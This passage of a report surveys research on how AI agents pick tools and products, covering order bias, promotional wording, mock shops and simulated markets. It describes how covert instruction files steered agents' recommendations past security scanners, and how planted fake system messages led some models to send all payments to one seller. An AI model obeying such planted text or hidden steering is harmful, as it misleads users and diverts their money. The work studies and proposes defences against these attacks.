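Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common or fuller version of the part being tested and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that version, and γᵢ is the effect of being in place i. The sum in the denominator runs over all the tools in the list. Among the effects clearly different from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for input fields and 1.48 for server names. If position had no effect, a tool with common input fields competing with two that have unusual ones would receive exp(3.82) ÷ (exp(3.82) + 2), or about 96% of requests, at the median. An advantage of 1.48 would give it about 69%, compared with 33% under an even split.

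Across the experiments, a tool's position in the list can decide the choice when little else does, but a stated requirement can override position. In Li, Qiao and Gao's order-placing task, with two tools that differed only in name, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92 to 100% of trials. When the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for that, every model picked that tool, even when it was listed second. When that field was combined with the name `recipient_id`, three of the models picked the only suitable tool in just 53 to 67% of trials.

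The two studies got different results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It picked the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time in Wang's exploratory study, but always picked the first in Li, Qiao and Gao's order-placing task. Wang forced the model to call a tool and removed most of the randomness from its answers, while Li, Qiao and Gao did neither. The tasks and prompts also differed, and neither study tested which of these differences mattered. A model's preference can also change within a study. When praise appeared beside a numerical limit, nano strongly favoured second place instead of first. A supplier therefore can't assume that first place is always best, and an agent provider can't correct the bias just by handicapping the first tool.

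Blankenstein and colleagues found little consistent correlation between promotional words and how often models picked a tool. They compared 50 real tools that differed in many other ways, and the best predictor was how closely a description matched the request. Wang changed only the praise, which is a better test of whether praise can sway a model. The correlation is better evidence of how much praise explained models' choices among listings that suppliers had written, which may have been very little.

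The apparent conflict over input fields also arises because the two studies edited different things. Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling the fields' descriptions changed the models' choices less than any other edit, but they didn't alter the fields' names or structure. Li, Qiao and Gao changed both the names and the structure.

### Shared instructions that change the criteria

A supplier can also influence an agent without changing any listing. Many agents load Skills, which are reusable instruction files for a kind of task. Outsiders often write these files and share them through separate directories. A shopping Skill might tell the agent how to weigh price against quality. *A Finger on the Scale* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a file could covertly favour one option while the request, the listings and their order stayed the same.

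In one task, the agent recommended a sports product from a fixed list, and the altered Skill favoured the brand Li-Ning. In the other, it chose one of five Python software packages for handling data, and the altered Skill favoured polars. The text added to each Skill used plausible advice and examples to change how the agent compared the options, without ordering it to pick the favourite.

Each task had 50 requests, each run three times. Li-Ning's share of recommendations rose from 37% to 81%, and Polars' share of selections rose from 0 to 63%. The agent always returned a valid choice in the right format, so its user would have seen nothing unusual. Li, Chen and colleagues developed the Skills with Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested them unchanged on five other models, where the favoured brand gained 20 to 51 percentage points and the favoured package gained 53 to 100. The Skills also worked in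 two complete coding agents.

None of six security scanners flagged the subtly altered Skills, although in each task four of them caught a cruder version that openly told the agent what to choose. Three public directories of Skills accepted the subtle versions without a warning about the steering. The scanners mostly look for commands that hijack an agent, and advice to prefer a certain kind of shoe doesn't resemble such a command.

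It is less certain that users were worse off. An automated judge gave the code written with the favoured package a slightly lower average score (0.51 compared with 0.56), but nobody ran the code to see whether it worked. Li-Ning may be a good choice for many of the shoppers, but the objection is that a company with an undisclosed interest set the criteria.

A directory can't prevent this by cleaning up its tool listings, because every listing may be accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest testing the agent's behaviour. An agent provider could run the same requests with and without a Skill, or swap the brand names in the listings, and check whether the agent's choices depend on the products or the brand names. This takes more work than scanning a file for suspicious phrases, but the provider could do it before adding the Skill to its agent.

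### Remedies and how well they work

Suppliers have little reason to give up praise on their own, and Wang calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. With mini, stacked praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 10. Suppose two identical tools compete for 1,000 calls at a cent each, with the effect of list position averaged out. If both listings are plain, each supplier earns $5. If one adds praise, it earns 10 ÷ 11 × $10 = $9.09, and its rival earns $0.91. If both add praise, each earns $5 again, minus the cost of writing it. A supplier that then removed its praise would lose $4.09, so both will keep it unless it costs more than that.

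A directory could remove the incentive by hiding sales text from agents. Wang tested this together with a format that lists a tool's capabilities and limits in labelled fields instead of running prose. The table shows how often the models picked the tool that could do the job when its rival had the praise but a numerical limit that was too small.

| How the listings appeared | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|
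| Prose | 49% | 89% |
| Structured fields, with the sales text beside them | 75% | 87% |
| Structured fields only | 88% | 100% |

Most of nano's improvement came from the structured fields themselves, while mini gained only from removing the sales text. Nano could already compare the numbers well enough in ordinary prose without praise, picking the capable tool in 84% of trials. Structured fields also cut nano's order bias in this test from 71 points to 20.

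Fields help only if their contents are true, and Wang did not test ways of checking them. Li, Qiao and Gao's results also suggest that if suppliers choose their own field names, they can compete over those instead. A directory would therefore have to standardise the fields as well as require them, much as Lù and colleagues want all websites to offer agents the same actions.

Randomizing the order of tools is the simplest way to address order bias. If a directory shuffled two identical tools for every request, each would come first half the time and receive about 500 of 1,000 calls. That is fair to the suppliers, but it doesn't help the agent choose better, because list position still determines which tool each user gets.

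Blankenstein and colleagues went further and took the final choice away from the main model. A smaller model first selected the tools that could do the task, and a random draw then picked one of them. Average bias for GPT-4.1 mini fell from 38% to 9%. The smaller model almost never selected an unsuitable tool, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. A random draw makes sense for five tools that return the same coordinates, but less so for product search, where one tool may find a better kettle at a lower price and a user would want the agent to learn which.

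In Sneh and colleagues' tests, rewriting every description in neutral language helped only partly. It cut the share of selections for a tool with a deliberately optimised description from 82% to 49% with DeepSeek's model, but only from 74% to 63% with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Neutral rewriting worked much better against the stock claims, cutting one tool's average share with Grok 3 Mini from 89% to 23%. An automatic filter for unnatural text did not help on its own, because the optimised descriptions read as naturally as the originals.

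Labels and warnings also had uneven effects. In Wang's exploratory study, a "Sponsored" label lowered the sales-heavy tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, but had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. Four of the five models still chose the labelled tool in more than half the trials. A mediocre star rating lowered its share by 13 to 42 points. A general warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only Claude, by 12 points. These results come from the three consumer tasks in which the sales text worked best.

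The evidence favours changing directories over warning agents, since one directory may serve many models and a warning that works on Claude may have no effect on the others. Without waiting for directories to change, an agent provider could use its own software to remove sales text, reorder the tools and arrange their limits into fields before the model reads the listings.

### From test pairs to real directories

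The experiments simplify the choice in ways that probably exaggerate some of the effects. Wang's models had to call one of two tools, whereas a real agent could try both, call neither or ask its user. The split of 860 to 140 applies only to identical listings. None of the models saw how well a tool had worked before, so a good supplier could not earn a reputation. The preregistered studies used two small models, and no experiment here tested the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models may do better, as they did in the Qwen3 family. Still, Li, Qiao and Gao found a strong order bias in models on sale that summer.

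In another respect, the experiments may understate the problem. A real directory holds thousands of tools, and a model normally receives only a short list that other software has drawn up. A tool that isn't on the list gets no calls, no matter how its supplier describes it.

The official MCP Registry leaves ranking tools to others. The Model Context Protocol project calls the registry's data "deliberately unopinionated" and expects other directories to copy it and add their own selections or ratings. The charter of the group that runs the registry, also published by the project, says that ranking tools or choosing between them is outside the group's work. Glama, which runs one of the other directories, explains in *MCP registry standardizing server discovery* (2025) that apps can add popularity stars and usage figures, then filter the results as they like. Anthropic also runs such a directory,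 and its *MCP Subregistry Server* names the official registry as a main source, which a subregistry may mirror or extend, for example by curating particular collections.

Ranking tools by usage would preserve the agents' biases. If models pick the first of two identical tools 86% of the time, that tool will soon have higher usage, and a directory that sorts by usage will keep it first. Occasionally shuffling the order would let the directory's operators find out whether a popular tool is better.

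OpenAI has its own directory for ChatGPT, and its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* invited outside developers to submit apps for review, with details of their MCP connection. ChatGPT can use an app when the user names it. It can also find one from the conversation and the developer's names and descriptions, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Openai Apps and how they will work (has it been disclosed)*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT app submissions* (2025) reported that the company was also experimenting with suggesting apps based on the conversation, how people use the apps and what each user prefers.

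App developers don't know how much each of these counts. In the forum thread *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users*, developers asked OpenAI to explain its ranking signals and what affects an app's visibility. One reported getting no traffic. Secrecy makes a ranking harder to game, but it also keeps developers from finding out whether the company favours its own products or partners.

OpenAI's *App guidelines* forbid text that manipulates how the model selects other plugins, such as an instruction to prefer one over the rest, and require accurate descriptions that don't disparage alternatives. These rules would cover many of the optimised listings in the attack studies. It is less clear whether they cover superlatives such as "world-class", which aren't manipulative in the usual sense and which OpenAI would struggle to prove inaccurate. Superlatives were, though, the most effective single kind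 of praise in Wang's tests.

Search engines auction advertising positions, but Wang knew of no tool directory that does the same. Suppliers would have reason to bid, because moving from second place to first would bring a tool about 720 more of every 1,000 calls when its rival is identical.

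## Simulated shops and markets: experiments on agents that buy

Researchers have studied how agents choose what to buy in mock shops and in simulated markets where agents buy from other agents. In both settings, agents respond sensibly to price and quality, but a product's place on the page, or the order in which offers arrive, can matter more.

### Eight products on a page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They gave the agent a screenshot and told it to choose a good product for a typical person. It could not scroll, compare pages or read reviews.

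In each trial the researchers shuffled the positions and randomly altered the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products and an "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement, on another. Because they assigned the badge at random, it was unrelated to quality, so any effect came from the badge itself. Each model went through nearly 4,000 trials.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to each feature, with the same type of equation that Li, Qiao and Gao used for tools. If an agent picks a product with probability p, a change to the listing gives a new probability:

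new p = p × eᵇ ÷ (1 − p + p × eᵇ)

Here b is the model's weight on the feature multiplied by the size of the change. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, b is about 1.9 for the badge, and e to the power 1.9 is about 6.7. If Gemini would pick a product 10% of the time without the badge, it would pick it about 43% of the time with the badge (0.67 ÷ (0.9 + 0.67)).

The table applies this to a product that starts at 10%. Allouah and colleagues give the figures for the tag, the badge and the rating, and the other figures follow from their estimates.

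| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price cut by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moved from second row to first | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a careful shopper would. Their response to price was also close to what marketing studies find in people. It is harder to judge whether they were wrong to favor the badge, because they could not know it was random, and a real shop's endorsement may reflect returns or complaints that a buyer can't see. They had less reason to favor the top row, since they could already see all eight products. On these estimates, Claude would pick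 a $43 kettle in the top row as often as the same kettle at $20 in the row below.

According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, GPT-4.1 tended to choose products from the left column, Claude from the centre and Gemini from the right.

Giving agents structured data does not remove the problem. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of records, like one an API would return, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini the third. The badge and the tag also still affected the agents' choices.

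Sellers usually buy advertisements to get a better position, so the penalty for the "Sponsored" label, which suggests that agents discount advertising, has to be combined with the gain from moving up. Paying to move from the second row to the first would still work with Claude and GPT-4.1, where a labelled product's chance of being chosen would rise from 10% to about 25% and 20% respectively. With Gemini it would rise only to 11%.

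Cherep and colleagues ran similar tests on a more realistic shopping site in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). According to MIT Media Lab, their system, ABxLab, intercepts each page between the website and the agent, changes a price or rating or inserts a nudge, and records what the agent does next. A nudge is a cue meant to sway a choice without changing what is on offer. The agents' choices shifted substantially and in predictable directions. Psychologists often attribute such biases in people to limited attention and memory, but Cherep and colleagues point out that agents show them without having those limits.

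### Rewritten listings and updated models

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by changing only a product's description. They ran 200 trials with eight products, then gave a second model the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one listing without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same orders.

The rewritten product gained 2.7 percentage points of market share on average with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. But in three-quarters of the combinations of product type and model, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, while a few rewrites gained more than 20 points. One desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title put the size, the material and "non-slip" near the front. The same pad gained about 5 points with Claude and 2 with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could be chance.

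A clearer title may help a buyer, so this is less troubling than the false claims in some experiments on tools. But the pad gained at its competitors' expense even though neither it nor their products had changed.

Sellers can also lose customers when an agent provider updates its model. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The researchers reran the same shop and found a different bestseller in several categories. The most popular toilet paper, for example, changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and one Fitbit watch lost 25 points. The preview had slightly avoided products in the top row, while the final version preferred them.

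Programming agents show a similar instability outside the mock shop. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) recorded 2,430 choices of software tools by Anthropic's programming agent. In about 12% of the picks that could be identified, the agent wrote the feature itself instead of using a supplier's product. When Amplifying, Ong and Vikati's research group, repeated the prompts with the newer Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the models wrote their own code more often. A supplier could lose business after such a change of model even if no rival had improved.

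### Markets with agents on both sides

Shops can use agents too, and then the buyer's agent has to ask questions and compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated such a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer might want flautas from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, messaged some of them, received offers and paid for one.

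The researchers scored each purchase by what the customer gained:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the dishes. If flautas cost $11 on average, getting them for $10 at a suitable restaurant is worth $22 − $10 = $12 to the customer. Paying $8 at a restaurant without the required live music is a loss of $8, because fit is 0.

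Agents running on the leading companies' models, using an ordinary keyword search, did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the other requirements. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible gain. Much of an agent's success therefore depends on the search function, which belongs to the market's operator.

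Customers did worse when their agents received longer lists of search results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its purchases.

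Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that the agents' preference for early offers may explain part of the fall, because an agent that messages more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first and then accept it. The agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases and hardly ever the third. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 when hiring a contractor, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests.

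These agents had instructions to find the lowest price that met the customer's needs, so taking the first acceptable offer went against their instructions, though it can be reasonable when time is short. If real agents behave the same way, a business would gain more from answering quickly than from charging less. The owner of the market could then also charge a seller to have its messages delivered a second before the others'.

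A business's place in the search results mattered much less here than in the mock shop. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, wherever the search listed them. This is probably because the agents could talk to several businesses before deciding, and so were influenced by the order of the replies instead of the order of the list.

Some businesses in the simulation also lied in their descriptions, inventing awards and customer numbers and warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive text posed as an emergency system message and claimed that competitors were closed or under FBI investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything. GPT-4.1 and Gemini were also hard to fool, though the fake emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often followed hidden commands and sent every payment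 to the business that had planted the commands.

As in the tool experiments, sellers had no reputation to lose, so lying probably looks more profitable than it would be in a lasting market.

### The same mistake a million times

People make shopping mistakes too, and most of us share some of them, such as clicking the first search result. But people differ in taste, patience and knowledge, so their mistakes are spread over many products. An agent provider gives the same model to millions of users, so if that model undervalues products in the second row, it does so for all of them.

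The following numbers are invented to show the difference. Suppose a million people each buy a kettle, and each purchase has a 10% chance of being a mistake that costs $5. On average, that means 100,000 mistakes and a loss of $500,000, whether or not the mistakes are related. What changes is how far the total can stray from the average. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of that distance, is:

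√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here n is the number of purchases, p is the chance of a mistake, and r is the correlation between mistakes in any two purchases. r is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together.

| Illustration | Correlation | Standard deviation | Number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shoppers | 0 | 300 | Nearly always 99,000 to 101,000 |
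| Shoppers with slightly similar habits | 0.01 | 30,000 | Usually 70,000 to 130,000 |
| One agent with one shared error | 1 | 300,000 | None nine times in ten, otherwise a million |

In the last row, the worst outcome costs buyers $5 million, ten times the average. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the total a hundred times more variable. A million kettles at $40 each is also a small market. Fortune (2025) reported that US consumers were expected to spend $253 billion online during that year's holiday season, more than 6,000 times as much.

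The averages are equal only if nobody exploits the error. A sales trick that works on one person may fail on the next, but wording that sways a shared model can sway it for every user who asks for the same thing. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to look for such wording, and the error rate will rise if they find it. But the provider can also correct a shared error for every user with one update, which isn't possible with human shoppers.

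### When competition between models helps

Competition between agents can make very large failures rarer but smaller ones more common. Suppose four agents each serve a quarter of the buyers, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting kettles wrong. The chance that all million purchases go wrong falls from 10% with a single agent to 0.01%. The chance that at least a quarter of them go wrong rises from 10% to 34%, because any of the four agents could fail.

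This works only if buyers are spread across several models and the models err in different ways. Some of their biases do differ. For example, the models favour different columns in the mock shop and different positions in Wang's lists of tools. If no single position attracts every agent, a seller can't win the whole market by buying one.

Other biases point the same way in every model. All three responded strongly to the "Overall Pick" badge. If they shared a million purchases equally, a product that started with 10% of sales would end up with:

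(24.3% + 19.9% + 42.6%) ÷ 3 = 28.9%

That is about 189,000 extra sales from a badge that the shop itself awards. A shop that gave the badge to its own kettle would steer all three agents toward it, and switching agents would do little to protect a user. Competition between agents does more to counter bias from a model than bias from the shop.

Models may also agree because they learned from similar text. Latent Space asked leading models to recommend products in 161 categories, mostly of interest to software developers, and in 28 of them every model had the same first choice. In some of these categories, that product may be the best. The models disagreed about coding agents, where Claude models tended to recommend Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's models tended to recommend OpenAI's Codex. These preferences partly cancel out across the market, but each user still gets advice that favours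 the company that made the model.

Agents don't simply reproduce what people would buy, either. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared real shoppers with agents simulating customers, as both used Amazon's assistant Rufus for the same tasks. An agent and a person chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases, though two people would seldom agree either in a catalogue that large. More strikingly, the agents added something to the basket in 76 of the 80 sessions where they were free to buy nothing.

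### What agents can do for buyers

An agent can ask 20 restaurants about parking in the time a person needs to phone one. It can also follow a stated preference closely. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to prioritise price, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by 81% for Claude, 165% for GPT-4.1 and 101% for Gemini, compared with about 20% without that instruction. The effect of the shop's badge almost disappeared. Explicit requirements had a similar effect in the tool experiments.

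A user who asks for "the cheapest kettle that holds 1.5 litres and has a rating above 4.5" will probably get a better result than one who asks for "a good kettle". Instructions work less well against unintentional biases. Telling the agents to ignore a product's position made no clear difference to Claude or GPT-4.1, and reduced but didn't eliminate the bias in Gemini. An agent provider would do better to shuffle the products, ask the model several times and take the most frequent choice, although this costs more.

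Detailed instructions have a drawback when the agent talks to sellers. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue that a seller can work out how much a customer would pay from how the agent describes the customer, even if it never mentions a budget. An agent that introduces its user as a busy surgeon furnishing a second home may get a higher quote. The provider could limit this by having the agent send only the product requirements.

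Agents have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, then represented each one in an online market. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, according to the newsletter AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers. Participants rated the deals about 4 out of 7 for fairness, and nearly half said they would pay for a similar service. This is good evidence that agents can complete ordinary sales, but the ratings don't show whether the volunteers could have got better prices themselves.

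### What newer models have fixed

Agents have improved most clearly on choices with one right answer. Some models in the mock shop passed over a cheaper but otherwise identical product, explaining that the low price might be a display error or an outdated listing. Allouah and colleagues report that newer models make fewer such mistakes. Models have also improved on harder shopping tasks. In *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 28.1% on shopping, up from 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google has since released another generation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resisted crude manipulation better than GPT-4o did.

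Biases in choosing between acceptable products have lasted longer. The mock shop's researchers later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. In a poster on that work, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that a product's position still affected whether it was chosen, and that this effect still varied from model to model. Sponsored tags still lowered a product's chances and endorsements still raised them. A better model may keep such a bias, because ordinary tests of shopping skill don't count choosing the first of two equally good kettles as an error.

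The preference for first offers doesn't seem to weaken as models become more capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation better than any other model in Microsoft's market, but it was also among the quickest to accept the first offer. An agent provider could address this without waiting for a better model by having its software hold all replies until a deadline and then show them to the model together, in random order.
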